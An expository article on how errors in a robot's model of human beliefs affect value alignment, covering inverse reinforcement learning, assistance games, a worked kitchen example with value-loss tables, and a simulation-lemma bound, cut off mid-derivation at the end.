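# Robustness of value alignment to errors in a robot's model of human beliefs

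## Why a robot that learns human values must model human beliefs

Value alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what the people they act for actually want. In one family of approaches, a robot (here, any AI agent that acts for a person, with or without a body) infers what a person wants by watching what she does, then helps her get it, instead of being programmed with the goal. But people act on their beliefs, and some of those beliefs are false. If the robot is wrong about what she believes, it can draw the wrong conclusion about what she wants, even when it has observed her behaviour accurately. Research on the robustness of value alignment studies how much worse off such mistakes leave her, and which mistakes about her beliefs do the most harm.

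*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. His action is the same either way, so a robot can only choose between these explanations if it has other information, such as that Ben hates anchovies. An action is therefore evidence of a preference only when combined with an assumption about what the person believes. If a robot's designers never wrote down such an assumption, the robot still has an implicit one, usually that the person is right about everything.

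### Reading preferences from behaviour

The standard description of the person's situation is a sequential decision problem. When she takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A reward function assigns each state and action a number that represents how much she likes what is happening. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action she might take in each state. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it brings on average. Discounting multiplies the reward by another factor of γ at each later step, where γ is a number below 1, so distant rewards count for less. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

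Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. This is the reverse of planning, which starts with a reward function and works out how to behave. In IRL, a preference parameter θ represents whatever is unknown about the reward, which might be as simple as "coffee" or "tea", or a list of weights on speed, comfort and cost.

To work backwards the robot first needs a forward model: if she wanted this, how likely would she be to do that? A model on which people always take the best action is too brittle, because a single slip would rule out the truth for good. Most of the literature therefore uses a Boltzmann-rational human, who picks better actions more often but not always:

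π(a | s; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a; θ))

The number β sets how reliably she chooses the best action. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. If she has two options and one is worth 1 more than the other, she chooses the better one nine times in ten when β is about 2.2.

Bayes' rule then turns the forward model round. The robot starts with a prior P(θ), its probabilities before it has seen anything, and multiplies each by the likelihood of the action it saw:

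P(θ | a) ∝ π(a | s; θ) × P(θ)

*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out the Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the robot multiplies the prior probability of each possible preference by the likelihood of each observed action given that preference. Suppose the robot starts out considering coffee and tea equally likely, and a coffee drinker would make a certain move 90% of the time and a tea drinker 10%. After seeing that move once, the robot gives coffee a probability of 0.9.

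Nothing so far mentions belief, and that is the gap. Q(s, a; θ) is the value of the action in the real state of the world, under the world's real dynamics. A person has no access to that number. What she has is the value she expects given what she takes to be true, so the choice rule should contain her belief, b_H:

π(a | b_H; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(b_H, a; θ))

Each action now depends on two unknowns, a preference and a belief, and the robot has to infer them together by putting a prior on pairs of the two. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that does this. In one case, a simulated person walks across a grid of streets by a roundabout route and ends up at a vegetarian café. A noodle shop in the area is closed, and she may or may not know it. If she was confident that it was open, the best explanation of her route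 is that she likes noodles a great deal and set out to get some. If she did not believe it was open, her route carries no information about how much she likes noodles.

Evans and his co-authors argue against using the noise parameter β to account for mistakes caused by false beliefs, because noise and false beliefs affect choices differently. Random slips go in every direction and average out as the robot observes more. A false belief biases choices the same way each time, so a robot that treats it as noise grows more confident in the wrong answer. Their clearest numbers come from temptation, which also biases choices consistently. A simulated person ends up at a doughnut shop on two trips out of three and at a vegetarian café on the third. A model that allows only for noise infers that she prefers doughnuts, while one that also allows for giving in to nearby temptations assigns a probability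 of 0.59 to her preferring the café. People who judged the same kind of route also explained it by systematic causes rather than unexplained error.

Cognitive scientists also study this inference, because people routinely make it about each other. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models it as a joint inference about what an actor wants, believes and can see. This approach, called Bayesian theory of mind, is the usual starting point for robots that model belief.

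### The assistance game

IRL also assumes that the robot only watches the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with this. First, a robot that adopts a person's reward function as its own will want coffee for itself in the morning, when it should want her to have coffee. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher. The robot would learn more if she showed it where the spare supplies are and if it asked what the button with the steam symbol is for.

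Their remedy was to treat the two as players on the same team. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which later authors mostly call the assistance game, is a game between a human H and a robot R, given by

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of states of the world.
- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
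- Θ is the set of possible preference parameters, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward, which both players share.
- P₀ is the probability distribution from which the starting state and θ come.
- γ is the discount factor.

The game begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, act, earn the same reward, and see each other's action. Versions differ on who moves first within a step. Because the players share a reward, the robot gains by learning and the human gains by teaching, though the definition includes neither aim. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected reward.

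The robot keeps a belief b_R, the probability it assigns to each θ, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each human action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and b_R. This reduces the game to a planning problem for a single agent with a partly hidden state, a type of problem that already had algorithms.

Those algorithms were slow because each step of the plan had to consider every possible rule mapping preferences to human actions. With three actions and ten possible recipes, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided considering them all by computing the human's response directly from the robot's plan. Their method also dropped the requirement of a perfect human. It works for any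 human whose action probabilities depend on her Q-values, such as a Boltzmann-rational human.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a Boltzmann-rational human in an assistance game who chooses actions partly for what they would teach the robot. In a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes and β = 5, the team cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the human taught and the robot expected her to, compared with 46% when the human ignored the robot's learning and the robot used standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). At β = 1, where the human makes many errors, the rates were 29% and 24%. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the framework to repeated interactions in which the human and assistant both learn their policies as they interact.

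### What the human has to know

The definition assumes the human knows more than people usually do. Malik and colleagues call her a "full information agent", and their speed-up depends on her being one. She sees the true state, plans with the true T, and can follow the robot's learning from the outside. Each of these is an assumption about human beliefs, and each can fail in a different way.

A person can be wrong about T, which stands for how the world works, and so about what her actions lead to. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a man who smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. A robot that assumes he knows the medical facts will conclude that he cares little about his health, and may act on that conclusion in decisions unrelated to smoking. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should serve the man's actual wish or the one he would have if he knew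 better. An assistance game makes a substantial and easily missed assumption that helping him means serving the second, because its reward depends on what really happens to him.

People may also not know what has happened. Both players in the game see every state and every action, whereas people leave the room and forget things. In a well-known experiment with 18-month-old infants, an adult puts an object in one of two boxes, and it is then moved to the other, either in her presence or while she is away. She then tries to open the empty box and fails. Infants given the chance to help went to the empty box more often when she had been present for the move, as if she must want that box for some other reason. When she had been away, they more often opened the box that held the object. *Actions do not speak louder than words*, a study of tasks of this type, reports that the result replicates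 at least in part and that infants may be tracking the adult's goal, not her belief. Whatever the infants are tracking, a robot in their place would need to know what she saw and what she remembers. *More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models odd-looking behaviour as the sensible result of a fading memory, and its method recovered the person's memory limit from fewer than 100 steps in a simulated navigation task.

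The remaining assumption concerns what the robot knows. A toy example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why the human's beliefs about this matter. A human makes two office items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one type or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and θ is 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. So she gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best joint policy, she makes one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas someone who ignores the robot does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. How the robot should interpret her two items therefore depends on whether she thinks it is still learning from her.

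The early versions of the game dealt with this by letting the human know the robot's belief. In the 2016 paper, both players know P₀, and the optimal pair of policies is the one they could achieve by coordinating perfectly in advance. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a real person cannot observe the robot's belief, b_R, but they assume that she can compute it or infer it from the robot's behaviour, and treat her errors as noise in her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) also assumes that both players know P₀, so either can work out what the robot believes. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this unrealistic and gives the human a separate estimate, b_H(b_R), of what the robot believes. This estimate is a second-order belief, a belief about another agent's belief. When it differs from b_R,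 her lessons can fail to teach the robot what she intends.

A person can also misjudge a robot's abilities. In *Goal Alignment* (2023), the robot keeps an explicit model of what the person believes about it, and assumes that her goal contains nothing outside the outcome she expected from it. If the robot can bring about everything in that outcome, it will satisfy her real goal, even without knowing which parts she cared about.

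### Two cupboards

The reward a robot loses by being wrong about a person's beliefs is easy to compute in a simple example. A kitchen has coffee in the right-hand cupboard and tea in the left. A woman wants coffee or tea, each with probability 1/2. With probability q = 0.9 she believes the two are the other way round, perhaps because someone rearranged the cupboards while she was out. She walks to the cupboard where she thinks her drink is 90% of the time and to the other one 10% of the time, which is the Boltzmann rule with β at about 2.2. The robot knows where both drinks are. It sees which cupboard she walks to and fetches one drink, for a reward of 1 if it is the drink she wanted and 0 if not.

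Suppose she walks left. If she wants coffee, either she has the cupboards mixed up and goes where she meant to (0.9 × q), or she has them right and slips (0.1 × (1 − q)). The probability that she walks left is therefore 0.1 + 0.8q if she wants coffee and, by the same reasoning, 0.9 − 0.8q if she wants tea. The two drinks were equally likely to begin with and these likelihoods add up to 1, so the probability that she wants coffee, given that she walked left, is also 0.1 + 0.8q. At q = 0.9 this is 0.82, so the robot should fetch coffee even though she is walking towards the tea.

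The robot has only an estimate of q, written q̂, and after seeing her walk left it gives coffee a probability of 0.1 + 0.8q̂. Watching her will not by itself correct the estimate, because a woman who wants coffee and has a 0.9 chance of a swapped picture of the cupboards walks left 82% of the time, and so does a woman who wants tea and has a 0.1 chance of one. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general result of this type. They use the word planner for everything that turns a person's reward into her behaviour, including her mistakes, and show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because reversing both the reward and the planner in the true account gives another account of the same behaviour that is about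 equally simple. Their theorem allows planners far stranger than a mistaken belief about cupboards, but the robot still has to get q̂ from something other than her walks, such as knowledge of who was at home when the cupboards changed, and its estimate can be wrong.

The expected values below show how much worse the robot does with a wrong estimate of q when the true q is 0.9. They cover walks to the left and to the right because, by symmetry, the robot treats the two in opposite ways.

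| Robot's estimate q̂ | Probability of coffee after a walk left | Drink it fetches after a walk left | Expected value | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.900 | coffee | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 | coffee | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.660 | coffee | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.508 | coffee | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.492 | tea | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.00 | 0.100 | tea | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The value is 0.82 for every q̂ above 0.5 and 0.18 for every q̂ below it. At exactly 0.5, the robot has no reason to prefer either drink. Value loss is the expected reward of the best robot policy for the real woman minus that of the policy the robot chose with its wrong model. The best policy earns 0.82 rather than 1 because a walk is an imperfect clue even when the robot has q exactly right. An error of less than 0.4 causes no loss, and every larger error causes the same loss of 0.64. Any general bound on the loss from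 mispredicting people must allow for such a jump.

The bottom row shows the robot that does not model her beliefs. It assumes she is right about the cupboards, so it interprets a walk to the left as a wish for tea and is wrong 82% of the time. More evidence makes it worse. If she sets out to the left three times and is called back each time before she opens the door, this robot reaches odds of 729 to 1 in favour of tea. A robot with q̂ = 0.9 puts coffee at about 0.90, and further walks to the left would not raise that figure, because they show only where she thinks her drink is, not whether she is right.

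The shape of the curve depends a lot on the robot having only two options. If it can also ask her which drink she wants, with a reward of 0.7 after a penalty for asking, it still fetches coffee when q̂ is 0.9. Once q̂ falls below 0.75, it is unsure enough to ask, which loses 0.12, so a smaller error now reduces the reward. But it keeps asking until q̂ drops below 0.25, so the full loss of 0.64 now occurs only when the error exceeds 0.65.

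## How errors in a belief model and the resulting losses are measured

If the robot in the kitchen has a wrong estimate of q, it is wrong about what the woman is likely to believe. It may then also be wrong about where she will walk, which drink she wants and which drink to fetch. Researchers measure errors at each point, and a large error at one point can lead to no error at the next.

### Distances between the model and the person

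The L1 distance between two probability distributions p and p̂ adds up their differences and ignores the signs:

‖p − p̂‖₁ = Σₓ |p(x) − p̂(x)|

The L1 distance between two probability distributions is 0 when they are identical and 2 when they have no outcome in common. Total variation distance is half of this, and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If the woman has the cupboards mixed up with probability 0.9 and the robot estimates this probability as 0.7, the L1 distance between the two distributions over her beliefs is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the total variation distance is 0.2.

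The same formula compares predicted with real actions. When she wants coffee, she walks left 82% of the time and the robot predicts 66%, so the L1 distance is 0.32. The prediction error ε is the largest such distance over all histories and all preferences. The distance is also 0.32 when she wants tea, so ε is 0.32. This is smaller than the distance of 0.4 between the real and modelled beliefs because her occasional slips make the two beliefs harder to tell apart from her actions. If the robot is right about everything except her beliefs, ε cannot exceed the largest L1 distance between the real and modelled probabilities of those beliefs, and it can be far smaller. For example, if she always went left first to get a cup, her first step would be the same whatever she believed about the drinks, so an error about those beliefs would not affect the robot's prediction of that step.

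When a person has false beliefs about how the world works, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the error in the robot's model of those beliefs by comparing transition probabilities. For every state and action, it takes the L1 distance between the probabilities the person assigns to each next state and those the robot's model assumes she assigns. The largest of these distances is the measure of error. If she thinks a coffee machine works 99% of the time and the robot's model assumes she thinks 90%, the distance for pressing its button is 0.18, because the probabilities of working and failing each differ by 0.09.

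For actions they use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log of the ratio between real and predicted probabilities:

KL(p ‖ p̂) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x) / p̂(x))

For the coffee drinker, the KL divergence is 0.064, using natural logarithms. KL divergence has no upper limit. If she does something 1% of the time and the robot gives it a probability of zero, the L1 distance may be only 0.02, but the KL divergence is infinite. Such a large penalty is appropriate for a Bayesian robot, because seeing one action that it thought impossible under the true hypothesis can make it rule out that hypothesis permanently. The L1 distance is at most √(2 × KL), so it must be small when the KL divergence is small, but a small L1 distance doesn't limit the KL divergence.

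A robot predicts people in many states, so Hong and colleagues define two ways to combine the separate divergences into one number. The worst-case divergence is the largest in any state and for any preference. The weighted divergence is an average over the states the person actually visits, given her true preference. Suppose the robot predicts the woman perfectly except at the cupboards, where she spends 1% of her time. The worst-case divergence is then 0.064 and the weighted divergence is 0.00064. Hong and colleagues use the worst-case divergence to show that even a model that is close everywhere can lead to bad inferences, and the weighted divergence to prove an upper limit on the inference error. The weighted divergence is weaker as a safety measure because it gives little weight to a place she rarely visits, such as a medicine cabinet, even if a mistake there would harm her the most.

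### Measures of harm

Value loss comes closest to measuring what the woman cares about, but it depends on the task. Hong and colleagues avoid such measures because the reason to infer a reward function, instead of copying behaviour, is to use it in new situations. Someone could construct a situation that magnifies almost any small disagreement about rewards. They instead measure the squared distance between the inferred and true preference parameters, ‖θ̂ − θ‖².

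That distance can be a poor measure of value loss. Suppose a cup of tea is worth 1 to the woman and a cup of coffee is worth 2, but the robot infers 10 for coffee. The squared error is 64, yet the robot correctly fetches coffee and she loses nothing. Now suppose coffee is worth 0.99 and the robot infers 1.01. The squared error is only 0.0004, but if the robot is choosing a machine that will serve her 1,000 cups, it buys a coffee machine instead of a tea machine and she loses 10. Hong and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that rewards may not change smoothly with their parameters.

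Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, instead use the log loss, −log P(θ | behaviour), where θ is the true preference and P is the probability the robot gives it after watching the person. They average this loss over preferences and behaviour. The loss is 0 if the robot is certain of the true preference, and 0.693 if it thinks the person is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea.

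The kitchen example allows a direct comparison. The true q is 0.9 throughout.

| Robot's estimate q̂ | L1 between beliefs | Prediction error ε | KL divergence | Log loss | Value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.029 | 0.501 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.471 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.064 | 0.535 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.212 | 0.683 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.232 | 0.704 | 0.64 |
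| 0.00 | 1.80 | 1.44 | 1.436 | 1.907 | 0.64 |

Only the value loss changes much between 0.51 and 0.49. From 0.49 down to 0, the log loss nearly triples while the value loss stays the same. In this example the log loss is always 0.471 plus the KL divergence, so a better prediction of her walk means a better inference about her drink. This follows from the example's symmetry and does not hold in general.

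The robot in the bottom row (q̂ = 0) also does worse than one that infers nothing from her walk. A robot that ignored her walk would have a log loss of 0.693 and fetch the right drink half the time, while the robot with q̂ = 0 does so 18% of the time. Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could leave the robot's estimate further from the truth than its prior.

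An average can hide how unevenly losses are distributed. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) simulated robots with five kinds of mistake about which options a person had. The median loss was zero for every kind, because the robot's beliefs usually shifted too little to change its route. For one kind, the mean loss was about 2.1 and the largest was 24.7. They compared each robot with one that had the correct model and observed the same human behaviour, so the loss was sometimes negative because the robot with the wrong model did better by luck. Value loss cannot be negative, because it averages over everything the real person might do and compares the robot with the best possible policy.

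### Belief errors and other errors in the human model

Beliefs are only one part of a human model. The Boltzmann rule, written out in full, has four places where the robot can go wrong:

π(a | b_H; θ) = exp(β × Q(b_H, a; θ)) / Σ_{a′ ∈ C} exp(β × Q(b_H, a′; θ)), with θ in Θ

The robot may be wrong about the human's belief b_H, how reliably she chooses (β), the set C of options she chooses from, or the set Θ of preferences she could have.

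An error in β can be harmless. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives orders from a fallible person and decides each time whether to obey. One version acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the single θ that makes the person's orders most probable. They proved that a wrong β leaves this robot's actions unchanged if the person is Boltzmann-rational, the reward is a weighted sum of features and each decision is independent of the last. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means more mistakes.) This holds because β and θ enter the likelihood only as a product. If the true β is 2 and the robot assumes 0.5, it estimates every weight at four times the value it would have found with the right β, but it ranks the options in the same order, so the person loses nothing despite the large parameter error.

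The result does not extend to robots that also use a prior, including the one that Milli and colleagues prove optimal when its model is right. Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that the woman wants tea. She knows where everything is, and she walks to the coffee. If the robot assumes she picks the right cupboard 90% of the time, it calculates a 0.69 probability that she wants coffee and fetches coffee. If it assumes 70%, the probability is only 0.37, and it fetches tea. The maximum-likelihood robot fetches coffee in both cases. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, later found that overestimating β can seriously damage Bayesian inference.

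A set Θ of possible preferences is more dangerous when it omits the person's true preferences. A robot that acts on an estimate from Θ will never carry out an order unless some θ in Θ makes that order best. If the robot assumes the person can only want coffee or tea and she asks for water, it will bring her coffee or tea however often she repeats the request. Milli and colleagues warn of "disastrous effects" from such a model. In their simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features still eventually learned what she wanted.

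They also found a way to detect missing features. A maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, so it can obey for a trial period and check how often an estimate based on a single order would have led it to follow that order. If the rate is well below 100%, the robot probably lacks features and should keep obeying. A trial of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them after the trial when none were. An error about beliefs can pass the same test. Each walk in the kitchen is consistent with wanting one of the two drinks, so a robot with q̂ = 0 never observes behavior that conflicts with its model.

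Mistakes about the options resemble mistakes about beliefs more closely. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that thinks she compared it with the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. One could equally say that she does not know the cheap packet is there. In the formula, an option she overlooks is missing from C, while an option she misjudges is still in C but has the wrong value. In their most harmful class of error, the person's best available choice can be worse than everything else the robot thinks she could have done. In one simulation, the person took the less bad of two routes through lava, and the robot inferred that she wanted long routes with a lot of lava.

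Errors about beliefs can also reverse the inferred preference, and maximum likelihood does not prevent this. After the human walks left, a maximum-likelihood robot fetches coffee if q̂ is 0.51 and tea if q̂ is 0.49, whatever positive β it assumes.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal beliefs

All of these measures require knowing the person's true beliefs or preferences. In a simulation the researcher has chosen both, but nobody has a direct record of either for a real person. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly for this reason. If they had asked volunteers what they wanted, they would have had to rely on assumptions about which biases affect the answers.

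In the kitchen, "she wants coffee and thinks it is on the left" and "she wants tea and knows it is on the left" predict the same walk, so observing more walks does not change their relative odds.

Steinhardt and Evans argue in *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017) that errors in a belief model are dangerous because the usual training corrects a model that predicts an action wrongly, but not one that predicts the action correctly and attributes it to the wrong value. For example, someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about what she values.

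Steinhardt and Evans also argue that a wrong model can fit better than a nearly right one. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that says she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A perfect model of her goal would predict all 100, but a model with the right goal and small mistakes about how she pursues it might get two days wrong and so score worse. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect a model with the right goal to predict the details of real behaviour better, but they offer a counterexample from language modelling. At the time, models that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than models built on it. The analogy is loose, but good predictions alone clearly do not show that a belief model is correct.

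More data would not solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorem, that any reward function can be made to fit any behaviour, for a robot that already knows what the person does in every state. They then apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. In the kitchen example, a robot with no assumptions about how the woman errs can do no better than toss a coin, which guarantees an expected loss of 0.5 out of a possible 1.

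A robot can exclude the strangest planners by assuming that people act on their beliefs to get what they want, but both explanations of the woman's walk satisfy that assumption. The robot still needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as approximately rational. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree in their judgements of one another. But they also cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

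Economists have the same problem when they estimate preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with 10 states and two actions. Behaviour supplies 10 independent numbers, but the person's beliefs about what each action leads to consist of 200 probabilities, and the rewards must be estimated as well. The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, which means that her beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and it fails whenever she has the cupboards mixed up.

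People face the same ambiguity. Evans and colleagues showed 40 people the roundabout route to the vegetarian café, without saying what the walker liked or knew, and asked them to explain it. Some wrote that he had set out for the noodle shop and found it closed, and others that he was avoiding being tempted by doughnuts. The program's explanations covered much the same range. With such evidence, a robot can probably do no better than report several explanations with their probabilities.

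### What other evidence can add

The most direct remedy is to ask. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that telling a robot to make coffee every morning at 8 is much easier than making it oneself for several days while the robot watches. The robot can also ask the woman where she thinks the coffee is. If she answers accurately, it can interpret her walk correctly 90% of the time, which raises its expected reward from 0.82 to 0.90. If she misreports her belief one time in 20 and the robot always believes her, its expected reward is 0.86. Asking assumes that she knows what she believes and has a reason to report it. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) designs questions that give people who maximize expected utility a reason to answer truthfully. In an assistance game, the shared reward should already give her that reason, but she may still not know what she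 believes.

A robot can also infer what someone believes from what she could have seen. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020) describes a system that tracks people and objects in video, including scenes filmed from several viewpoints. One person puts a cup of noodles in a microwave and leaves, a second takes it out, and the system must predict where the first will think it is when she returns. This assumes that people notice and remember what happens in front of them and that nobody tells them about the rest. Gaze shows where someone was looking, so less has to be assumed about what she noticed, but people can look at something without noticing it. *Who is Mistaken?* (2016) tries to learn characters' beliefs directly from visual scenes, and represents each character separately because two people in one scene can believe different things. Even people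 who see the same thing may form different beliefs about it. In an example from *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022), Igor and Jane see the same dog, but only Igor, who is afraid of dogs, comes to believe that it might hurt him.

Watching someone in several tasks helps most when one of the two unknowns is fixed in at least one task. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis servers, who we can safely assume want to win the game. With the reward known, and some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, researchers can infer what servers believe about their chances from where they direct their serves. Ghosal and colleagues also used known rewards to measure β. They gave people four practice rewards to pursue, collected five responses for each, and applied the fitted value to new tasks.

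The robot can also hold beliefs fixed and learn the preference. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the observer choose the environments in which it watches a person, and assumes that she behaves optimally in all of them. A person with unknown false beliefs does not meet that condition, so the useful environments are those where she is unlikely to be mistaken. Suppose the robot puts both drinks on the counter in plain view and the woman reaches for the coffee, a choice she gets right 90% of the time. Later she walks to the left-hand cupboard. If the robot began with no idea whether she had the cupboards mixed up, it can now put the probability that she does at 0.82. The walk alone would have left it at 0.5. The inference fails if she wanted coffee the first time and tea the second.

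## How much value a wrong prediction of human action can cost

Even a robot that asks questions and keeps track of what people have seen will predict their actions with some error. The reward the robot can lose as a result has an upper limit that depends only on the prediction error ε, the largest possible reward and the discount factor. This limit comes from the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002 and which bounds how far a wrong model of an environment can distort an agent's estimate of a policy's value. In an assistance game, the error is in the robot's model of the person, who is part of its environment.

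### Deriving the bound

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R_max. At each step the person acts, and the robot sees her action and responds. Her action probabilities may depend on her preference θ and on the whole history, so she can learn, forget, or react to the robot. The robot's model has the correct prior over θ and the correct environment dynamics, but the probabilities it assigns to her actions are wrong by up to ε in L1 distance.

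Suppose the robot follows the same policy π in two runs, one with the real person and one with the modelled person. If their action probabilities differ by an L1 distance of ε, the two distributions overlap in all but ε/2 of their total probability. The runs can therefore share random draws so that, as long as their histories match, the two people act differently with probability at most ε/2 at each step. While the people act alike, the robot sees the same history, takes the same actions and earns the same reward in both runs.

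Count steps from t = 0. By the time the reward for step t arrives, the person has acted t + 1 times, so the runs have separated with probability at most (t + 1)ε/2. Once they have separated, their rewards differ by at most R_max. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most (t + 1)εR_max/2. Multiplying by γᵗ and adding up all the steps gives the series 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ)². So if V(π) is the policy's value with the real person and V̂(π) its value with the modelled one,

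|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ εR_max / (2(1−γ)²)

The effective horizon 1/(1−γ) appears twice because a longer horizon has more steps at which the human can surprise the robot, and because an early surprise can reduce every later reward.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the lemma in its usual form. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has a reward error of ε_R and a transition error of ε_T, a policy's value under the model differs from its true value by at most ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²). If the whole history counts as the state, mispredicting the person changes the expected reward by at most ε/2 and the probabilities of the next history by at most ε. Substituting these for ε_R and ε_T gives the bound above.

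Let π* be the best policy for the real person and π̂ the one that looks best in the robot's model. The value loss splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. Each of the others is at most εR_max/(2(1−γ)²), so

value loss ≤ εR_max / (1−γ)²

The worst case is a model that makes the right policy look worse than it is and the wrong one look better.

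### Why the bound covers mistakes of inference

The argument covers mistakes in inferring the human's preferences, even though those inferences don't appear in it. A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns an action, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the robot gets from one to the other by Bayes' rule, a single best guess or a lookup table. A robot that interprets a walk to the left as a wish for tea is following the rule "after a walk to the left, fetch tea", which is one of the policies being compared. The wrong human model causes harm by leading the robot to rate this policy as the best one.

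A wrong prior over preferences adds a separate term to the bound on value loss. If the L1 distance between the wrong prior and the right one is ε₀, the two runs start with different preferences with probability at most ε₀/2, so the extra loss is at most ε₀R_max/(1−γ). *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control* (2018) gives conditions under which the loss from using a policy that is optimal for the wrong prior goes to zero as that prior approaches the right one.

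The bound also requires the human's policy to stay fixed while robot policies are compared. Her actions can depend on what she has seen the robot do. But if she reads the robot's manual and adapts her policy to it, her policy may differ from one robot to the next, in which case the bound doesn't apply.

A robot can easily get wrong how a person's actions depend on history. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated robots helping people who were still learning which options were good. Robots that ignored this learning were worse than no help in almost every case. Robots that modelled some kind of learning, even the wrong kind, generally did better than robots that assumed the person nearly always picks the best option. But people who usually picked the option that had done best so far, and otherwise picked at random, got useful help only from a robot with exactly the right model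 of them.

### When the bound stops being useful

Total reward cannot exceed R_max/(1−γ). The bound reaches this maximum when ε = 1 − γ, so at or above that value of ε it is true but uninformative. At γ = 0.9 this happens at ε = 0.1, which in a choice between two actions means getting the human's probabilities wrong by five percentage points. At γ = 0.99, half a percentage point is enough.

Some of this comes from the way the derivation adds up errors. The quantity (t + 1)ε/2 goes on growing past 1, which no probability can do. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of the chance that the two runs are still together, which is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ⁺¹ after t + 1 actions. Applied to a mispredicted person, their formula becomes

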